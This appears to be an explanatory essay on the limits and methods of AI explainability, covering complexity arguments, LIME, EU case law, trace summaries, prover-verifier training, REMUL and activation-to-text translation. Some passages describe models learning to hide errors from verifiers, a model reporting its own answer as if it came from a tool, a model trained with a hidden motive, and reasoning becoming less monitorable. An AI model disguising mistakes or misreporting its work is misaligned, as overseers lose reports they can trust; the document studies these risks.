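Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a version of the argument that applies to any model. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function f. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Rao makes three assumptions:

- An AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs, and how it computes them does not matter.
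- An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f.
- People can understand g if K(g) is below some limit.

The "complexity gap theorem" is then

if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model. To prove it, suppose that g matched f on every input. They would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

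The theorem guarantees only one input on which the explanation is wrong. For an image classifier, that input could be a pattern of pixels that no camera will ever produce.

Rao also makes a stronger claim about random functions, that even an explanation only slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated. In the ten-fact example, a writer could copy 768 of the 1,024 answers and fill in the other 256 with whichever answer is more common among them. This description is about a quarter shorter than the full table but wrong on at most 128 inputs, an eighth of the total. The same method works for larger tables.

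Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, tolerate some error, or accept explanations that people can't understand. But the proof measures error by the worst case, so an explanation that is wrong on one input counts the same as one that is equally wrong on a million. If regulators instead measured the average error on the inputs a model actually receives, the theorem would not rule out a simple explanation with negligible error.

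The first two assumptions also mean the theorem is not about faithfulness. A calculator that works in binary and a child doing long multiplication compute the same function, so Rao would count each as a perfect explanation of the other, even though they work differently.

The third assumption, that shorter programs are easier to understand, is often false. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes but much harder to read. Developers can also train a neural network to play a board game entirely through games against itself. The training program and the starting number that fixes its random choices together describe the finished network exactly, and may be far shorter than a list of its weights. The second premise could therefore be false of this network, yet nobody could use the description to understand why the network made a particular move.

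### Trained models are not random tables

Models learn from data that contain patterns, so they should be easier to describe than random tables. Rao's own results show how much this difference could matter.

If a model's output changes gradually as its inputs change, a writer can describe it approximately by dividing the range of possible inputs into cells and recording one output for each. Halving the error requires halving the width of the cells along every input. With ten inputs, this multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 1,000 inputs, it multiplies the number by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the method unworkable. But real data rarely fill the whole range. If the 1,000 inputs vary together so that ten numbers are nearly enough to describe each case, halving the error multiplies the number of cells by only about 1,024.

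Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are even more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they hypothesize that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

Some evidence suggests that real networks don't have short, accurate descriptions. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) discusses attempts to imitate networks with decision trees. Imitating a useful network tends to take a very large tree, and limiting the tree's size makes it less accurate. This might only mean that trees are a poor way to describe networks. Nobody can settle the matter by calculating a network's Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can calculate it for every function. So we still don't know how many trained models the second premise is true of.

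### Explaining a single decision

An explanation of one decision has to be accurate for far fewer inputs than an explanation of the whole model. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. For positive numbers, the simpler rule "the output is the same as the input" is exactly right.

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how a method called LIME could explain why a model refused someone a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, changing details such as the salary or the total debt, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients indicate which details mattered most for applications similar to this one. A detail that LIME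 treats as unimportant could still have changed the decision if it had been very different.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, which they think people need to know to make it safe. The experiment with tagged X-rays supports them, because an accurate heat-map of an untagged X-ray could not reveal that the model relied on tags in other X-rays. Someone contesting a single refusal may not need to know about such flaws, but a bank deciding whether to use a model does.

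### Leaving out detail

A short explanation can leave something out without stating anything false. For example, "income counted most" leaves out the other factors but doesn't deny that there were any, as "only income counted" would.

Rao's theorem covers only explanations that give an output for every input. In the ten-fact example, a partial explanation might be that the answer is yes whenever facts 1 and 2 are both true. This rule covers 256 of the 1,024 combinations and leaves out the other 768. If it is right about all 256, it is both short and entirely accurate, so the argument's conclusion does not hold for partial explanations like this one.

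Readers may assume that anything an explanation leaves out did not matter. In the film review example, a reader who saw only "disappointed" highlighted would not suspect that "Iran" had determined the label. A writer can make this mistake less likely by adding a few words to say that other factors also counted.

A description can also leave out detail by being more abstract. Erasmus and colleagues point out that one can describe a network at the level of its electronic circuits, its nodes and layers, or just its inputs and outputs. Someone who says that Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit may be describing its method accurately without mentioning any weights.

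Abstraction does not get around Rao's theorem, though. If an abstract description correctly predicts every output, it is short and exact, so the model is not complex in Rao's sense. Otherwise, the description omits details that change the output for some inputs. It can accurately describe the model's general method, but it needs to mention any exceptions.

### Explanations that nobody understands

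Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity makes a model harder to understand but no less explainable. On one established account of scientific explanation, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and observations. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron and steel, and someone has brought a magnet close to it. Replacing that law with several detailed laws about magnetic force and motion would make the explanation harder to follow, but it would still be an explanation because the ball's movement would still follow from the premises. They make the same case for three other accounts, based on statistics, causal processes and mechanisms.

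They apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in mammograms. When a hospital used it, its classifications matched experts' 90% of the time across four categories. To explain one classification, a person could list the values of the image's pixels, the network's structure and every weight, and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from this list, so on their view the list is an explanation, even though no doctor could make sense of it.

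Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, for instance by restricting it to a single patient or replacing the network with a simpler approximation.

An accurate explanation of a complex model may be too long for people to understand. This arguably reflects the limits of human understanding and doesn't show that no accurate explanation exists. Length and accuracy still conflict when someone replaces a network with a small decision tree, which is short enough to follow but may not match what the network does.

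### Inaccuracies that help people understand

Fleisher accepts that simplified explanations are inaccurate but argues that people can still learn a lot from them. He is replying to critics who call methods like LIME mere rationalisation. They point out that LIME's linear model works quite differently from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, so they conclude that it provides only an illusion of understanding.

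Fleisher agrees with the critics about how LIME works, but not with their conclusion, because scientists often learn from models that they know to be false. One example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature, and R a constant. The law treats the gas as if its molecules did not interact. A more complicated equation accounts for these interactions and is accurate under more conditions, but the simple law is close enough for many purposes and easier to understand.

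Another example is an explanation of why vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find food. It uses a model that assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would obscure how sharing benefits a bat when others later return the favour.

Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies are useful in similar ways. A linear model is easier to follow than a network. LIME also sets the influence of minor details to zero, which draws attention to the ones that made a difference. Because it concentrates on small changes, it can show applicants what they might realistically do to get a different result.

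The comparison with the gas law shows that an inaccurate explanation can still be valuable. But physicists know which of the law's assumptions are false and when the law stops working. Fleisher's account of setting values to zero similarly relies on competent users recognising that the zero is not literally true. A loan applicant who reads that their address had no influence will probably believe it.

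Fleisher also concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He says people should judge the methods as they judge scientific models, for instance by how well they predict. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise defends interpreting a model after the fact, provided that researchers check the results against evidence. Most people who receive an explanation of a decision about them cannot check whether the explanation is accurate.

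### Using a model simple enough to show

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by switching to a model that people can read. She argues for this in her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which Fleisher discusses. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no difference between the two.

According to Fleisher, Rudin argues that for many uses a readable model, such as a decision tree or a linear model, is about as accurate as a neural network. Fleisher agrees that developers should choose the readable model in those cases, but he notes that many developers find neural networks significantly more accurate at tasks such as recognising images and translating text.

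The pneumonia model supports Rudin, since doctors could find and remove its asthma rule. However, a readable type of model is not enough. The hospital readmission model of the same type had thousands of terms, and people could not predict the output of even the eight-feature model of property prices. Rudin's solution therefore works only when a very small model is accurate enough for the task, or when the reader has time to study a larger one.

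### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered what a company owes to someone who is not an expert. The operator had refused the Austrian customer a €10 phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good.

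An expert appointed by a Viennese court recommended much fuller disclosure. The company would have to reveal the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

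The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. Neither the algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court added that the complexity of the process does not excuse a company from explaining it.

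Its reasoning starts from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do that effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. A complete list of weights might therefore be an explanation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense and still not be enough in law.

The Court requires explanations to be both accurate and short. Even for a complex model, telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, so the Court does not require a description of what the model would do with every input.

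A company can find out what would have changed a decision by running the model again with different data, however complex the model is. "You would have passed if your income had been €200 a month higher" is short, and it is exactly true if the model gives that result. The company still has to decide which changes to mention. Telling a customer that she would have passed if she were ten years older might be accurate, but it wouldn't help her because she can't change her age.

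A short explanation can also be false, and the customer may have no way to tell. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was easy to read but apparently did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. The Court held that the company had to explain any mismatch. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore see the full formula even if the customer receives only a short explanation.

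## Methods for making reasoning easier to follow

Developers can make a model's reasoning easier to follow by changing what readers see, training the model to write more clearly, translating its internal activity into words, or training the readers. Any of these methods may make readers more confident, so it matters whether readers also get better at finding errors.

### Summaries in place of raw traces

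The simplest method is to show a summary, as the developers of the leading commercial models already do. People find summaries much easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people rated explanations of answers to five questions about which facts held at the same time. Each person saw one kind of text. One group of 25 read DeepSeek-R1's traces. GPT-4o-mini used those traces to write summaries of under 100 words for a second group and after-the-fact explanations for a third. The last group read traces that a program had put together from the relevant facts, so every step was correct.

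| Average rating | R1 trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps (1–5) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings could not be 4.84, so they are presumably averages.

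The second row shows why such ratings need careful interpretation. People thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the traces, even though a summary leaves out most of a long trace. They had no way of knowing what GPT-4o-mini had dropped, so they could judge only how complete the text seemed.

The study also cannot show how summarising affects bad reasoning, because the researchers summarised only traces that ended in the right answer. They prompted the summariser for "key events and outcomes", so it could easily have left out any arithmetic slip in a trace.

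The prompt for the later explanations is riskier because it presents the answer to GPT-4o-mini as correct and requests the reasoning behind it. If a developer used the same prompt for a wrong answer, the model would justify the mistake.

Making reasoning easier to read may not help people much with the task. In the experiment with LSAT-style problems, summaries raised trust in the chatbot but did not help people solve more problems.

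### Interactive displays

A developer can also keep every step and change only the layout. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with three interactive formats. The first split the text into steps that the reader moved through with buttons. The second showed the steps as lines of simplified code, next to a panel with the current value of each variable. The third was a graph in which each node was a quantity and each line was an operation, such as multiplication.

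Each of the 125 participants used one format to check ten solutions to primary-school maths problems. They had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step. The researchers had planted nine types of error, including missing steps, wrong operators and mistakes in converting units.

| Format | Errors detected | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
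| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People who used the graph missed 14.4% of errors, compared with 26.5% for those who read plain text, and they were about seven seconds faster. Few other methods have improved both speed and accuracy. With only about 31 people per format, the differences between the three interactive versions could be due to chance.

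It is unclear which part of the design helped. The interactive versions also gave each variable its own colour and kept the problem on screen beside a short summary of its key numbers. The plain text had none of these, so adding colour and a list of numbers to ordinary text might provide some of the benefit.

The study is also better evidence about finding errors than about recognising sound reasoning, since 450 of the 500 solutions the researchers prepared contained an error. A format that made people more suspicious of every solution would do well on such a set.

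Zhou and colleagues labelled every step, including the faulty one, before displaying the same content in each format, so changing the format could not hide a flaw. In practice, another model would probably have to turn a raw trace into a graph, and it might correct an error or drop a step. The solutions were also only four to seven steps long, and nobody knows whether a graph would help with a trace of a thousand steps. Lee and colleagues found that most errors in reasoning traces have no link to the final answer, and an accurate graph could let a reader see that at once.

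### Training a model to be followed

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that others find easy to check. An early example is the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, using primary-school maths problems. It has these steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. A stronger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
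3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on solutions from both provers, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the provers' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to get right answers could make its solutions harder to check.

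A more recent method, REMUL, rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning to the same answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, a "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each portion to three "listener" models, which finish the reasoning without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is

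r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

Here, a is the speaker's answer, aᵢⱼ is the answer that listener i reaches from portion j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The highest possible reward is therefore 9. Training makes the speaker more likely to write traces that earn high rewards.

This reward makes the speaker less accurate, so the researchers add a second stage that trains it on correct final answers. They leave the reasoning text out of the calculation so that this stage does not directly teach the speaker to reason differently.

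They tested two models, each with about 14 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning problems. They measured faithfulness with the usual hint test. The table gives simple averages over the four sets.

| Training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: hint acknowledged | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
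| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL (two stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Training only for correct answers made both models more accurate but less likely to acknowledge hints. Training only on the listener reward had the opposite effect. Combining the two goals in a single reward made both models slightly worse on both measures than no training. REMUL improved both measures, though it did not match the best result on either.

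The gains in faithfulness are small. An increase of 2.5 percentage points means the model acknowledges the hint in one more case out of 40. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for particular words, which could miss some acknowledgements and count passages that aren't acknowledgements. They also report that the traces became shorter, more direct and more legible.

They define reasoning as faithful if a similarly capable model can follow it to the same conclusion. But a clear textbook proof would pass this test even if the speaker had reached its answer another way. The hint results are better evidence that the trace reflects what the speaker did.

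A speaker could also exploit the reward by stating its answer in the first few lines, since every listener would probably repeat it. The researchers' other tests suggest that this did not happen. They interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. A model that gave its answer away at the start should depend less on the later part of the trace to get the answer right, but after REMUL training the models depended on it more, by up to 4.6 points on the researchers' scale.

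### Clearer, or only clearer-looking

Rewarding a model for being easy to follow may teach it to hide its mistakes. Suppose the speaker makes a sign error early in its trace. A listener that notices and corrects the error will probably reach a different answer, and the speaker will lose part of its reward. The speaker can avoid this loss by not making the error or by presenting it so smoothly that no listener notices. Both earn the same reward, because REMUL's first stage does not check whether the answer they agree on is correct.

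The sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game shows that models can learn to hide errors from people. The verifier trains on those errors and gets better at catching them, whereas REMUL's listeners do not train against a deceptive speaker.

To find out which of these a training method has taught, researchers could show people solutions from before and after the training and count separately how many right and wrong ones they accept. The numbers in this example are invented:

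| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct judgements if 90% of solutions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| After training, if the reasoning is clearer | 85% | 35% | 83% |
| After training, if it only looks clearer | 85% | 65% | 80% |

People might describe the reasoning in the last two rows as equally clear. The overall share of correct judgements also rises in both, because most of the solutions are right and people accept more of them. The problem is visible only in the figures for wrong solutions.

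These wrong solutions should be the model's own, because planted errors cannot show whether the model has learned to disguise its mistakes. Researchers should also compare the model's solutions to problems it gets wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a more accurate model might seem deceptive because its remaining errors are the subtlest ones.

Faithfulness needs a separate test, since a trace can be clear and have little to do with the answer. REMUL's developers inserted mistakes into traces and let the model continue. After training, the model's answers were more sensitive to the mistakes, which suggests that it was using the trace.

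### Whether readable reasoning costs accuracy

REMUL scored between 1.0 and 1.6 points below the models trained only for correct answers, so making reasoning easier to follow lowered scores only slightly in that experiment. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* suggests a larger loss. The researchers used each of the four kinds of text that people had rated to train four small models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 3,798 questions and tested them on 950 others.

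Training on R1's traces, which people liked least, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the least effective for training. The researchers conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should write separate explanations for users.

But the traces also differed in length and detail. R1's were long and wordy, the summaries had fewer than 100 words, and the program's contained little beyond the relevant facts. The small models may have learned more from R1 because it gave them more worked reasoning to imitate. Deliberately incorrect traces did about as badly as the program's correct ones, which also suggests that something other than clarity or correctness made the difference. A fairer test would compare long, clear traces with long, muddled ones.

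The experiment also measured what small models learn by imitating text, which may not be what a large model needs to write while solving a problem. It is good evidence that useful training text need not be readable, but weaker evidence that a model must become less accurate if it writes clearly.

Following the recommendation to write separate explanations spares developers from choosing between a readable trace and an effective one, but it reduces faithfulness because users then read a text that played no part in producing the answer. Someone would have to check that this text matches the trace and that the trace matches what the model did.

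### Teaching the reader

None of these methods helps much when the reader lacks a concept that the model is using, because even a clear sentence is hard to follow if the idea in it is unfamiliar. In that case, it may be better to teach the reader the concept than to change the model.

Chess provides some evidence that this can work. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and found positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and then studied AlphaZero's choices. Afterwards, all four were better at solving positions based on the same concepts.

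The study had only four players, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. Grandmasters have also spent most of their lives learning chess patterns, so they are about the best students such a lesson could have. In the quiz on retinal photographs, by contrast, even ophthalmologists did little better than guessing after practising on 50 images.

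Teaching readers to follow a model's reasoning does not reduce its accuracy or faithfulness, because the model stays the same. It does take readers' time, so it makes most sense for specialists who will meet the same kind of reasoning again. A customer who wants to know why a company refused her a phone contract should not need training to understand the reason.

### Translating internal activity into text

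Some of a model's reasoning never appears in its trace, so improving the trace cannot make that reasoning easier to follow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

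According to an account led by Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

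Cammarata is more optimistic about complete accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks are far easier to read than researchers had thought. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in an older image network that shaped the field's views, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Even if the hypothesis is right, understanding each neuron isn't enough to understand the whole network. The hospital readmission model was hard to follow because it had more than 4,000 terms, even though each one was easy to read.

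Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to translate internal activity. At each point in a text, a language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method uses two further copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a written description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards both copies for reducing the error

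‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy should do worse. The researchers score the result from 0, for always guessing the average activation, to 1, for rebuilding every activation perfectly. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 when this training began and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

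In one arithmetic example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a software tool for a problem whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the figure came from the tool. The translations suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

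The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. In one test, Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They then converted both versions back into numbers and used the difference to alter Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the output, though not reliably.

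In another test, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these translations. Without them, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a work that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several nearby points in the text were more often true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check. No one can directly check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning, so Anthropic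 tries to confirm them by other methods.

The same experiments provide direct evidence that accuracy and readability conflict. As training made the descriptions better for rebuilding activations, the writing got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited finished descriptions to test which features the second copy of the model relied on. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a hidden code. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially. Rao's theorem establishes only that a sufficiently short description must be wrong somewhere. This experiment also measures how much information is lost when a description is tidied in these specific ways.

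The method also takes a lot of compute because it produces hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to translate every token of a long transcript, so investigators have to choose which ones to translate.

### Matching the method to the cause

A reader who can't follow a 40-step argument usually can't tell whether one of the steps is wrong. Some methods make sound arguments easier to follow but risk removing the evidence that an argument is flawed.

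| Method | If one step has a sign error | If all 40 steps are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | May leave out the faulty step | Gives the reader much less to follow |
| Explanation written after the fact | May replace the faulty steps with valid ones | Is easy to read but may describe a different route |
| Interactive graph | Keeps the step and shows what depends on it | Makes it easier to keep track of the steps |
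| Training with listeners | May prevent the error or disguise it | Produces shorter and more direct reasoning |
| Teaching the reader | Makes the reader better able to recognise the error | Helps most when the method is unfamiliar |
| Translating internal activity | May reveal a cause missing from the trace, or invent one | Adds more text to check |

The most promising methods for finding flaws in a model's reasoning keep the original steps and help the reader inspect them. People found more errors with the interactive displays, which did this. Translating the model's internal activity is more useful when the model has not written down what drove its answer. Two-sided explanations may also prompt people to look for faults, although they don't record the model's reasoning.

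How to make intricate reasoning easier to follow depends on what makes it hard. Summaries and graphs can help when there is too much to take in at once. They do little for a reader who understands every sentence but cannot see why the model's method works. That reader needs a lesson, or a short argument like the one that shows why Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 gives the right answer.

Summaries and later explanations are the most likely to hide a flaw, because the reader sees only what their writer judged important. A developer could reduce this risk by linking each sentence of a summary to the steps it covers and marking the steps it leaves out. The reader could then start with the summary and open the original trace wherever something looked wrong. The links would not help if nothing in the summary looked wrong, so a developer should also test summaries on traces with known errors and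 count how many of those errors are still visible in the summaries.
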